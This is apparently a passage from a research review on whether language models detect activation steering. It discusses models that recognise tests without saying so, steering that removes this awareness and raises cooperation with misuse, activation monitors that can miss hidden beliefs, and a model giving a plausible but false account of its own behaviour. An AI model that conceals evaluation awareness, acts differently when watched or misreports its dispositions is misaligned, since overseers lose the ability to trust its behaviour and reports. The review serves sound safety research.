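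The LessWrong post *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026) reports small experiments with the released adapter and models. A steering vector for the role of a spy, made from unrelated role-play, produced correct descriptions about as often as the adapter did, which suggests that part of the adapter's effect is to change the character the model plays. Some of a steered model's answers may also be counted as correct descriptions when they only display the trained behavior. For example, when asked whether anything about it was unusual, a model trained to explain everything as a circular journey replied that its conversations were like winding paths that return to the start. Prefilling the start of the answer also caused false confessions. A misleading prefill made the model describe the wrong behavior even with the adapter attached, and a neutral prefill made the original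 model invent a behavior with or without the adapter.

### Changes that nobody intended

In all these tests, someone had chosen the behavior in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, instead studied the side effects of fine-tuning. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website, most of them trained by other people for ordinary purposes, and gave them 1,523 prompts that tested their safety. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it went along with a harmful request. Comparing each model's average score with the original model's showed whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime.

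The researchers trained adapters to report these differences in words, and the adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new categories. The most successful design received the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as two separate inputs at each layer. The adapter's advantage may come from being given this comparison, which a steered model would have to make itself.

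These questions were about how the model had changed. The training descriptions in Shenoy and colleagues' work were in the first person, such as "I downplay fire risks", so a successful model named its disposition and presented it as its own. The common guess also predicts that a model will present a steered trait as its own, but not that it can name the trait. The changes were also lasting ones, made to the weights. None of these studies attached an adapter to a model while steering it toward flattery, which would show whether the same training lets a model report a temporary disposition.

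## Steering of traits, styles and preferences

No published experiment appears to have steered a model with a range of trait, style or preference vectors and then asked it Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. *Latent Introspection* tried a single misalignment vector and did not count the result as detection. The closest other evidence comes from injected emotions and from one vector for capital letters. All other evidence on trait steering is indirect, because it shows how steering changes a model's behavior or self-description but not whether the model recognizes the steering.

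### Injected emotions and capital letters

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered three open models toward pain, sadness or fear while they answered neutral questions. Earlier researchers had derived the pain direction by contrasting descriptions of pain with descriptions of other unpleasant states. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. To measure how much a model could infer from its own words, he also showed it the steered answer with no vector active.

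Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B almost never named the injected pain. The one exception was Llama at the highest strength, which named it in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when it saw only the text. Qwen2.5-32B named it in none of 2,880 steered trials. A simple classifier trained on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models' answers left out.

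Trained denials do not fully explain this. Ferrara also tested Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter that other researchers had trained to stop the model from denying feelings. Under one wording of the question, the adapter replaced one default answer with another, and the model reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, with or without an injection.

The models did little better with topics. Ferrara repeated the test on the two smaller models with joy, anger, calm, ocean, bread and music. When Llama had to choose between two topics, it picked the injected one in 88% to 97% of trials at the higher strengths, but it did equally well from the text alone because its steered answers were about the ocean or bread. In Qwen2.5-7B, injecting joy, calm, ocean or music raised the probability of the right label slightly more than the text could explain, but injecting pain or sadness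 did not. So the results differed among feelings rather than between feelings and topics.

Asking the models while they were still being steered made little difference at moderate strength, where they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At high strength, their reports turned into gloomy prose. Llama then named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgments of a neutral passage by someone else, so the vector probably affected any statement about emotion. An unsteered model that read the steered answers recognized pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model wrote them. For the Qwen models, the unsteered model could often recognize an emotion that the steered model did not report in itself.

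The pain vector also affected choices. Qwen2.5-32B could press a button that deleted the user's photographs or one that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials under the pain vector and 29.2% under the sadness vector. In a related task, it chose to delete the user's files or photographs in 373 trials and never named pain afterward. But button order had a large effect in that task, so part of the change was a bias toward the first option.

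"Pain" may be the wrong name for this vector. It made Llama call itself guilty or worthless, but none of 160 test completions contained a word for physical pain. Even if "pain" didn't fit, the models could have reported some change, and they hardly ever did. More importantly, these models also failed to report steering toward topics, so their failure to report pain cannot show that feelings are especially hard to notice.

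There is little evidence on styles beyond the "all caps" vector that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed. *Introspection or confusion?* describes a test of the same kind of vector. The model in that test, asked to answer only yes or no, always denied having an injected thought when it was not steered and sometimes reported one when it was. Other vectors and random ones had a similar effect, so a "yes" was not evidence that the model had noticed a style.

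### What persona vectors change

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the standard tool for steering traits. According to Anthropic, the automated pipeline described earlier needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. Researchers can add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors can also help researchers find training data that would shift a model's personality.

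*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* measured how far persona vectors could move 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models. A trait was steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering raised it by at least 10 points. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and 7 in gpt-oss. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose the most.

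A model may not notice steering toward collaboration because it changes almost nothing. Steering toward sycophancy or hyperbole can change the model's behavior more visibly, which makes it easier to detect. Trait vectors can therefore differ widely in how detectable they are, as the topic vectors for garlic and silk did.

The name of a persona vector can also be misleading. In one experiment, researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with an "evil" vector, trained a new word to stand for the resulting kind of reply, and asked the model what the word meant. The model's descriptions were closer to dread than to evil, and for a "sycophancy" vector they were closer to warmth. Replies written to be dreadful but not evil also aligned strongly with the "evil" vector, although a judge scored them only 18.7 out of 100 for evil, compared with 92.9 for the steered replies. A model that reported "dread" after this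 vector was injected might therefore be right, but a grader expecting "evil" would mark it wrong.

### Dispositional and propositional content

Traits may be easier to steer than identities that depend on facts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the persona-vector method to 50 behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with simply instructing the model to adopt each one. A judge model scored how well the replies showed the behavior, from 0 to 100:

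| Type of behavior | Steering | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognizable roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak explain the gap by distinguishing dispositional from propositional content. Dispositional content is a tendency in how the model responds, such as neuroticism or sycophancy. Propositional content is knowledge that can be stated as a fact, such as that Marie Curie discovered radium. They argue that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but that a "Marie Curie" vector does not make the model draw on the facts of her life.

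The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, roles and styles reached the highest peak scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both analyses. The table also compares steering with instructions, not with the model's ordinary answers, and an assistant may score high on agreeableness or conscientiousness without either. Results varied widely across styles. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than an instruction.

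The distinction between tendencies and knowledge also differs from the one between traits and topics. A bread vector makes bread more likely to come up but supplies no facts about it, which is closer to strengthening a tendency than to adding knowledge. The result therefore can't show that traits are easier to steer than topics, and it isn't direct evidence about detection.

The study does suggest how steering could change a trait without leaving an obvious clue, since a vector that only strengthens an existing tendency need not introduce a foreign subject into the reply. But the steering in this study clearly made the replies worse. Across all behaviors, relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for instructions, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A model could have noticed that something was wrong by rereading such replies, without any access to its activations.

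### Risk-taking in words and in choices

A judge reading a steered reply can tell whether it sounds bold, but not whether the model would take bigger risks. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured behavior and self-description separately in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon to earn more, at the risk of a loss. For self-description, they used a general personality questionnaire and one about willingness to take risks. The games and questionnaires were in separate conversations, so answers in one could not influence answers in the other.

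The researchers made steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. Some vectors came from descriptions of risk-taking people, some from broad personality profiles that never mention risk, and some from direct instructions for a game, such as to take maximum risks. For the rest, the researchers sorted game positions by how far the model itself was inclined to go and contrasted the activations, without using any description of risk.

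The table gives the median effect of each group, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
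| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Vectors made from trait descriptions changed self-description in 31 of 40 tests but did not change choices in any, even at eight times the standard strength. One method of making these vectors followed the persona-vector recipe, so a persona vector for risk-seeking could make a model describe itself as bolder without making it play more boldly. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed its play in all 16 tests but affected its self-description only weakly and inconsistently.

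Instructions seemed to affect both. But the instruction vectors also contained cues for choosing large quantities. After the researchers removed these and other superficial components, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for the own-choice vectors.

The two kinds of effect were largely independent. Vectors that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description. Removing from the choice vectors everything they shared with the self-description vectors left at least 92% of their effect. The researchers could also combine one of each:

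v = normalize[(1 − β)B + sβS]

The vector B changes behavior, the vector S changes self-description, β sets the balance between them, and s is +1 or −1. "Normalize" means scaling the combined vector to length 1. If B and S are at right angles and β is 0.5, each contributes about 71% of its full strength, so both can still have an effect. Behavior and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with s = +1, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases with s = −1. A vector with s = −1 can make a model describe itself as more cautious while it takes more risks.

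The own-choice vectors are the more troubling result for unnoticed influence, because they changed the models' behavior a great deal and a questionnaire would have revealed little of the change. However, Kocielnik and colleagues never asked the models whether anything had altered them, and a model might notice a disturbance without connecting it to risk. The vectors may also represent something narrower than a taste for risk, since a vector made from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If a vector had only changed how a model plays a card game, the model could truthfully deny being a risk-taker.

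Conversely, a model steered with a trait-description vector may call itself a risk-taker even though its choices haven't changed. The vector may simply make that description more likely, as a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, without the model having noticed any new disposition. The trait description and the questionnaire may also share some content, though about two-thirds of the effect remained after the researchers removed directions for wording and for agreeing with the questionnaire's items.

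A dispositional vector can therefore change how a model acts, how it describes itself, or both. Models might appear to report their dispositions well in a test that used only persona vectors, but hardly at all in one that used only own-choice vectors.

### The German-cities result

One small comparison seems to favor topics over traits. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) is mainly about how to train a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. In a side experiment, Kutsyk and Zieliński injected vectors into three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. One had learned to give false answers to trivia questions, and another to add poisonous ingredients to some fish recipes. The third had learned to respond to numbers with the names of former German cities, such as Danzig, and then began bringing up German nationalism and Nazi-era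 history in other contexts.

The vector for each model was the average change that fine-tuning had made to its activations on ordinary prompts:

v = average h(fine-tuned model) − average h(original model)

The researchers injected it at all 40 layers while asking the model 12 general questions about its behavior. They prefilled the start of each reply to encourage disclosure, and measured the share of questions on which at least one answer described the learned behavior. This share rose by 25 percentage points for the German-cities model, but fell by 8 points for the model that gave false answers and by 58 points for the one that poisoned recipes.

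This covers only three behaviors, and the rise amounts to three questions out of twelve. Even if no question had changed in the other direction, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

The three vectors also differed in what they contained. Kutsyk and Zieliński converted each one into word probabilities at a late layer. The German-cities vector raised the probability of "Germany", "Deutschland" and similar words, while the other two favored no words related to lies or poison. Fine-tuning had changed the German-cities model even on ordinary prompts, but on those prompts it had left little trace of the other two behaviors. The experiment therefore compared one vector that contained the behavior with two that apparently did not, so it can't show that a model reports topics more readily than traits.

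Some of the German-cities answers also displayed the behavior more than they described it. One steered reply contained the phrase "the German Reich" and a place name, but no clear statement of what the model tends to do. As with bread and flattery, a topical vector can score well just by making the model mention the topic.

### Tendencies that models can describe

Other evidence suggests that models can report some of their dispositions. In *Tell me about yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency without stating it, and found that the models could then describe it. In a case that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Unlike models with the introspection adapters described earlier, these models were not trained to report anything about themselves.

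These models had their weights changed, but the change may work much like steering. Kutsyk and Zieliński report that Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the effect by showing that a common form of fine-tuning acts as a constant steering vector. They also cite Matthew Bozoukov and colleagues (2025), who found that a single steering vector could reproduce the full ability to describe a learned behavior. If so, a model can describe a tendency that it has only because of a vector, and a model steered toward a trait is in a similar position.

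Wang, Engels and colleagues found that this ability weakens when the behavior appears only after a specific trigger. Kutsyk and Zieliński found a similar failure in their three Qwen models, which gave no correct descriptions without extra training. A version of Gemma-4-12B that had learned to give false answers did better, describing the habit at least once in five attempts on 39% of questions. A constantly active steering vector has no trigger, so these failures may not apply to ordinary steering.

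Steering can also change a model's self-ratings. *Don't Ask* (2026) steered models along directions for states such as wellbeing during ordinary conversations and asked them to rate that state numerically. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the steering stayed on while the models read the question and answered it. The experiment therefore shows that the rating depends on activity along that direction, but it does not show whether the model was reporting an earlier state or the vector changed the number directly.

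The results on risk seem to conflict. Fine-tuning on risky choices led models to call themselves risk-seeking, but vectors made from a model's own choices barely changed its self-description. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen a normally weak link between behavior and self-description. Another possible reason is that training favors any change that makes risky choices likely across many examples, which could include a general idea of being bold. Subtracting activations from a card game, by contrast, may capture only how to play that game. No one has compared the two kinds of vector in the same model.

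### Describing a trait and recognizing it as imposed

A steered model that says "I take a lot of risks" may be describing itself correctly, but it has not reported an intervention. To recognize the trait as imposed, it would have to report that it is bolder than usual or that something outside it is responsible. Similarly, the students in Schwarz and Clore's experiments could report a low mood correctly and still mistake it for a judgment about their lives.

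The studies of learned tendencies test only whether models can describe those tendencies. When a fine-tuned model says "I take risks", it can also reasonably claim the trait as its own, since its current weights produce that behavior. A steered model that said the same thing would be wrong about what it does without the vector. The common guess predicts this error, so evidence that models can describe their dispositions refutes only the stronger claim that they have no access to them at all.

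A model can describe a trait from its present state or its recent replies. To recognize the trait as new, it must compare the trait with its normal behavior, which constant steering makes difficult.

In an experiment by Kutsyk and Zieliński, a model displayed a steered style without describing it or recognizing it as imposed. They had fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to switch to French after a rare trigger, and then steered it with a vector for this behavior while asking general questions about how it responds. At high steering strength, 99.8% of its answers were in French. One of them denied, in French, that there was anything unusual about it.

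They then added a second intervention that pushed the model back toward ordinary English, and prefilled its reply with the start of an admission that it sometimes responds in a particular way. In one case the model correctly completed the sentence by saying that it sometimes responds in French. It added that it does so only when the context suggests "that the user prefers the language", presenting the behavior as its own considerate choice. This explanation was plausible but false, because the model had learned to respond in French to the trigger, and the questions gave no sign that the user preferred French.

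## Why topics may be noticed and traits missed, and what follows for safety steering

No published experiment has shown that models notice topics more readily than traits. There are reasons to expect such a gap, but an apparent gap could also come from how researchers question the models. Five possible explanations lead to different expectations about the vectors that safety researchers use.

### Traits vary more than topics

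Steering is harder to detect along a direction in which a model's activations already vary a lot. Traits such as warmth, caution and formality vary from one user and task to the next, while a specific topic such as bread comes up in few conversations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the bread direction and 4 along the warmth direction, and that a researcher adds a vector of length 6 along each. The bread vector moves the activations 6 standard deviations from their average, while the warmth vector moves them only 1.5. A detector that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary conversations would then catch the bread vector almost every time and the warmth vector about 20% of the time.

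*The Assistant Axis* gives this idea some support by describing the default assistant as a character that models can drift away from. But nobody has compared the spread of trait and topic directions in a model that reports injections, and some results don't fit the idea well. Without steering, none of Llama-3.1-8B's ten completions of neutral prompts contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". With Ferrara's pain vector at moderate strength, nine of ten did. The model almost never reported a change, even though this was far outside its normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering toward joy had a small effect on the probabilities of the model's answers, although the unsteered model already used joyful words in 90% of its completions.

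Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma-3-27B mostly fail to detect random vectors, which is also hard to explain if the detector responds only to unusual values. Ordinary activations probably vary less along a random direction than along one the model uses for a concept, so such a detector should detect random vectors easily.

### The question asks about a thought

Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. If the injected vector represents bread, the model can answer both questions. Formality has no subject matter, so a model steered toward it could notice that it was writing stiffly and still truthfully deny having an injected thought.

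A test that requires the model to name what the researcher injected also favors topics, because steering can make the model say the right word even if it hasn't noticed the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) calls this shortcut causal bypassing, a term from Morris and Plunkett.

The wording of the question does not seem to fully explain why models miss feelings and traits. Ferrara tried eight ways of asking his two smaller models, including asking directly how the model felt, asking it to describe its state freely, and giving it a sentence to complete. None led the models to identify pain significantly more often than their own steered text allowed. He also made them choose between two labels, with no option of answering "nothing". Across 162 such comparisons, the vector shifted choices toward the correct label in 6 and away from it in 20.

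These models also rarely reported topics beyond what the text revealed, so they are poorly suited to testing the effect of wording. Gemma-3-27B would be a better choice, because its reports of injected objects depended heavily on how researchers introduced the task. A question that lists changes of tone, attitude and subject as possible answers would give the model a way to report a trait.

### Some vectors reach the reporting circuit

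A vector may go unreported because the parts of the model that produce the report barely respond to it. Zou and colleagues looked at attention scores, which determine how much a head draws on each position in the text. Just after the altered token, the injection changed the gate heads' scores 1.8 to 5.3 times more for concepts the models located well than for those they located badly, though the underlying changes were similar in size. With random vectors of the same length, the models found the altered token less often than chance.

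Refusal vectors might affect these heads differently. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) froze all attention scores at their unsteered values while steering three small models toward or away from refusal. The steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so it works mainly by changing the information that heads pass on rather than which tokens they attend to. The scores may still change under steering, but this result means that a refusal vector could change behavior without using part of the mechanism that made some of Zou's concepts easy to locate.

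A vector's direction also mattered after training. Ferrara trained an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B to report six vectors, including pain and fear, and the model named all six correctly on new tasks. Given a sadness vector absent from its training, it answered "pain" every time, and it called anger "fear" in 70% of trials. In both cases it chose the trained vector closest in direction. Other trained detectors also respond best to vectors that resemble their training examples.

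*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, suggests a broader version of this explanation. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. The study found that the model could readily put only a small part of its activity into words. A trait vector outside that part could change a reply without the model being able to report it. But post-training brought reactions such as empathy and safety concerns into that part, so it can evidently include some things that resemble traits.

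This explanation has the best direct evidence, but that evidence concerns differences among words. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 242 words reached a detection rate of 32% and 258 did not, and all 500 were topics. Nobody has shown that traits align worse with the reporting circuit than topics do. Zou and colleagues also didn't change the alignment directly to see whether detection changed. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to measure a vector's alignment first and use it to predict whether the model will report that vector.

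### A trait vector changes how the model answers

A flattery vector may make a model agree that someone has injected a thought even if the model noticed nothing, and a refusal vector may make it deny the injection.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reports on a vector meant to make models assert that they are conscious. In Qwen3.5-9B, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points on a 0–9 scale for questions about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and 3.4 points for plainly false claims, such as holding a passport. The vector made the model agree with almost any statement about itself, but a test with only factual questions would have missed this because the model's accuracy on general knowledge did not change.

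A vector can also make a model less likely to report a change. After the button task, Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-7B the same transcript with and without the pain vector active over it, and asked whether anything had changed. The model reported a change in 3.8% of trials with the vector and 10.4% without it. A random vector also lowered the rate, by 2.6 points, so only part of the drop seems specific to pain.

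These effects can create or hide a gap between traits and topics, depending on the trait, but they can't explain every report. With a strong fear vector active throughout, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself, but in only 7.5% of judgments about someone else's neutral passage. Word vectors seem less prone to these effects. In *Latent Introspection*, injecting them moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer, but by more on confusing ones. There is also no clear reason why a formality vector would favor "yes" or "no", so if a model missed formality, the cause would probably be something else.

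### The gap may disappear once vectors have equal effects

The last possibility is that traits and topics are equally easy to notice when they change the model's output by the same amount. This could happen in the toy case above if a reply seems unusually warm only when the model is 6 standard deviations from its average. A researcher who wants an obvious effect would then have to add a warmth vector of length 24, not 6, which would be as far outside the normal range as the topic vector.

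Steering vectors of equal strength can have different effects. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compared many stylistic traits in two models, using the best setting found for each. Bullet points, formal tone, informal tone and capitals for emphasis were among the ten most effective in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the ten least effective. A study that used rhyme as its style could conclude that models don't notice styles, even though the vector had little effect.

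One way to match vectors is by how much they change the model's next-word predictions. Ferrara rescaled his random vectors until they changed the predictions as much as the pain vector did, to within 3%. He measured the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. He gave his topic vectors the same relative strength as the pain vector but didn't match their effect on predictions.

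No single measure can establish that two vectors have equal effects. A bread vector changes a few nouns a lot, while a formality vector changes many words slightly, so the two may look very different to a reader even if their divergence is the same. A null result would also be informative only if the model clearly noticed some vectors, and Ferrara's models did not clearly notice any.

All five explanations could be partly right. The expectations below are based mainly on how unusual a change is in its context and whether it is likely to reach the reporting circuit. They treat a trait's effect on the model's answers as a source of error that researchers have to remove.

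### Removing something is different from adding it

Safety researchers often want to take something out of a model, such as its suspicion that someone is testing it. They do this in two ways, which can have very different effects. For a direction v of length 1,

subtraction: h′ = h − a·v

projection: h′ = h − (v · h)·v

Subtraction pushes the activation a fixed distance a in the direction opposite to v, whatever its starting value. Projection removes only the activation's component along v. Using the invented numbers again, suppose the model's activation along the bread direction is 0.5, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Projection changes it by 0.5, well within the normal range. Subtracting a vector of length 6 leaves it at −5.5, which is as unusual as a large push toward bread.

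This helps explain why Claude Opus 4.1 noticed reversed word vectors about as well as ordinary ones, and why the top gate in Gemma-3-27B responded to pushes in both directions. Those results involve subtraction, so they are weak evidence about projection. Subtraction and projection both leave the model with no content to name, so only the detection score is very informative.

Projecting out a direction can still produce an unusual state when the model would normally have a strong activation along it. For example, a request for help with a crime strongly activates the refusal direction, so removing that activation changes the state a lot. A detector that compares the resulting state with those from all conversations may still not flag it, because most conversations involve no refusal.

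### Predictions for vectors used in safety work

These predictions assume a model that clearly detects ordinary word vectors, and steering that changes its output about as much as those vectors do. To limit the effect of a general tendency to say yes, they refer to a choice between two passages, one of which the researcher altered. If the model has no preference for either position, the share of correct answers is

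P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the inverse of the function z used earlier. Low detection means a d′ below 0.5, or fewer than 64% correct answers where chance is 50%. Moderate detection runs from there to a d′ of 1.5, or 86% correct. The boundaries are arbitrary, but they make it possible for the predictions to fail.

| Change | Expected detection | Confidence | Result that would refute the prediction |
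|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the belief in a test | Low | Moderate | d′ above 1 |
| Adding refusal | Moderate on harmless requests | Moderate | d′ below 0.5 on harmless requests |
| Removing refusal | Low | Fairly high | d′ above 1 |
| Adding sycophancy | Low where praise fits, moderate where it doesn't | Low | No difference between the two settings |
| Adding honesty | Low | Moderate | Detection as good as for word vectors |
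| Removing honesty | Low, with unreliable answers | Low | Detection as good as for word vectors |
| Adding a persona | Low if close to the assistant, moderate if far from it | Moderate | Near and far personas equally easy to detect |
| Removing a topic by projection | Near zero if the topic is absent, low if present | High if absent, moderate if present | d′ above 0.5 with the topic absent |

Suppressing a model's belief that it is being tested moves it toward the state it is in during an ordinary conversation, which should seem normal to it. The belief is also only weakly connected to what models say. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts using the activations of six open models. But the correlation between the strength of this signal and how much a reply mentioned being tested was below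 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies didn't mention it at all. The prediction that a model will miss the suppression would be less secure in an obviously artificial test, where the text contradicts the altered state.

If a refusal vector makes a model refuse to explain how to bake bread, the model could notice that both its internal state and its reply are out of place. The result might be quite different if the model were simply asked, yes or no, whether it has an injected thought, because the refusal vector probably strengthens its trained tendency to deny having one.

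There is already some evidence on removal. Gemma-3-27B had a 7.3% false-alarm rate without its refusal direction, but removing that direction had itself altered the model on those trials. The model reported nothing on the other 92.7%, and even the 7.3% may come from weaker denials rather than from detecting the removal.

Removing the refusal direction also seems to act on something the model uses. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) disabled the connections that build up the refusal signal in Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring only the activation along the refusal direction recovered 94.2% of what the model had lost. Removing this direction should therefore leave the model in a state fairly close to the one it is in when nothing triggers a refusal.

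**Sycophancy.** In the same study, replacing only the activation along a sycophancy direction reproduced less than a third of the difference that a sycophantic instruction makes. Steering along that direction may therefore produce a state unlike ordinary sycophancy, which could make it easier to notice than its plausible tone suggests. It may also change how the model views its situation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that sycophancy-related steering made gpt-oss-20b more aware of being evaluated, by about as much as scheming-related steering did. The table gives this prediction low confidence because these considerations conflict.

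If post-training has already made an assistant fairly honest, steering it to be more honest should change little, so the model has little to detect. Steering it to be less honest may lead it to answer falsely when asked about the change, and no choice of question fully prevents this. A low detection score could therefore mean either that the model missed the change or that it noticed and gave a false answer. Researchers would need to measure the model's activations to tell which.

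Steering a model toward a pirate or villain persona moves it further from its usual assistant persona than steering it toward a helpful librarian does. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found signs of conflict in a model steered with an "evil" vector taken from a fine-tuned version, where some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. A model in that position might report that something is wrong, but if the persona takes over completely, the model may describe itself as the villain and see nothing unusual.

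Projecting out a topic direction, such as the one for bread, changes almost nothing in a conversation unrelated to that topic. If the user is asking about bread, the model might lose track of the subject and notice from the text that its answer makes no sense, which is different from noticing the removal.

For most of the vector additions, a steered model will probably tend to say yes when asked whether it meant its reply, because the vector also shaped the earlier state that the reply has to fit. A vector may also not have the effect its label suggests. The study of risk-taking showed that a vector can change how a model describes itself without changing its choices, or the reverse.

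### Steering models to act as if nobody is testing them

Models can sometimes tell when researchers are testing them and may behave better as a result, but they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

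Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could remove the effect of this awareness in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. For the test, they trained a model whose behavior differed in a known way between evaluations and deployment. They first trained it on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Other documents taught it that a certain cue always means it is being evaluated. Further training strengthened its habit of writing type hints during evaluations.

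They then added a steering vector that pushed the model toward believing it was in deployment, and the model behaved during tests as it would in deployment. They had made the vector from the original model, before any of this training, which matters because a company testing a new model doesn't have a labeled example of its hidden test behavior.

Their design also gives some evidence about whether the model noticed the steering. If it had noticed and taken the steering as a sign of a test, it should have kept writing type hints. The result suggests that it either didn't notice or didn't draw that conclusion. The second explanation is plausible because a vector that suppresses the belief in a test might also suppress the inference from "someone has altered my activations" to "this must be a test".

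Anthropic applied a similar method to Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release. The researchers made four vectors from pairs of prompts. Two contrasted evaluation with real use, one contrasted fiction with reality, and one contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the highest strength that didn't cause strange outputs. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

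Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a substantial effect. In automated audits, in which another model plays out long scenarios with Claude, it reduced how often Claude mentioned being tested and moderately increased misaligned behavior. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behavior stayed near zero. Steering also had no meaningful effect on sycophancy or on scores on a biology test used to check for deliberate underperformance.

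*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behavior that a model had otherwise not shown. Anthropic repeated the inhibition test on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and again saw more cooperation with misuse, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary.

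Steering Opus 4.6 almost eliminated spoken awareness of the test in the blackmail transcripts, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. Anthropic measured unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any token mentioned an evaluation.

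That measurement could be too high or too low. With 50 chances per transcript, a few mistaken descriptions could produce a high rate. Donnelly and colleagues tested such tools on a model they had trained to print a section sign whenever it recognized an evaluation. None of the tools they tried, which included activation oracles, ten simple classifiers and 22 readings from the Jacobian lens, predicted the sign consistently better than chance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about a different tool, which translates activations into text. It also detected signs that Opus 4.6 silently believed it was being evaluated, and fewer of them when the researchers made the test more realistic. But they acknowledge that the tool can invent details and that nobody can check its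 readings against the model's actual beliefs.

### How noticing would change the results

The system card doesn't mention any check on whether Claude noticed the steering in these tests. If Claude didn't notice, and the vector removed only its belief that it was being tested, then its steered behavior is a better guide to deployment than its unsteered behavior. Anthropic points out that the vector may have removed more than that, because wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognizes misuse. Suppressing that suspicion would then make Claude more cooperative with criminals than it would be in real use, so the test would overstate the danger.

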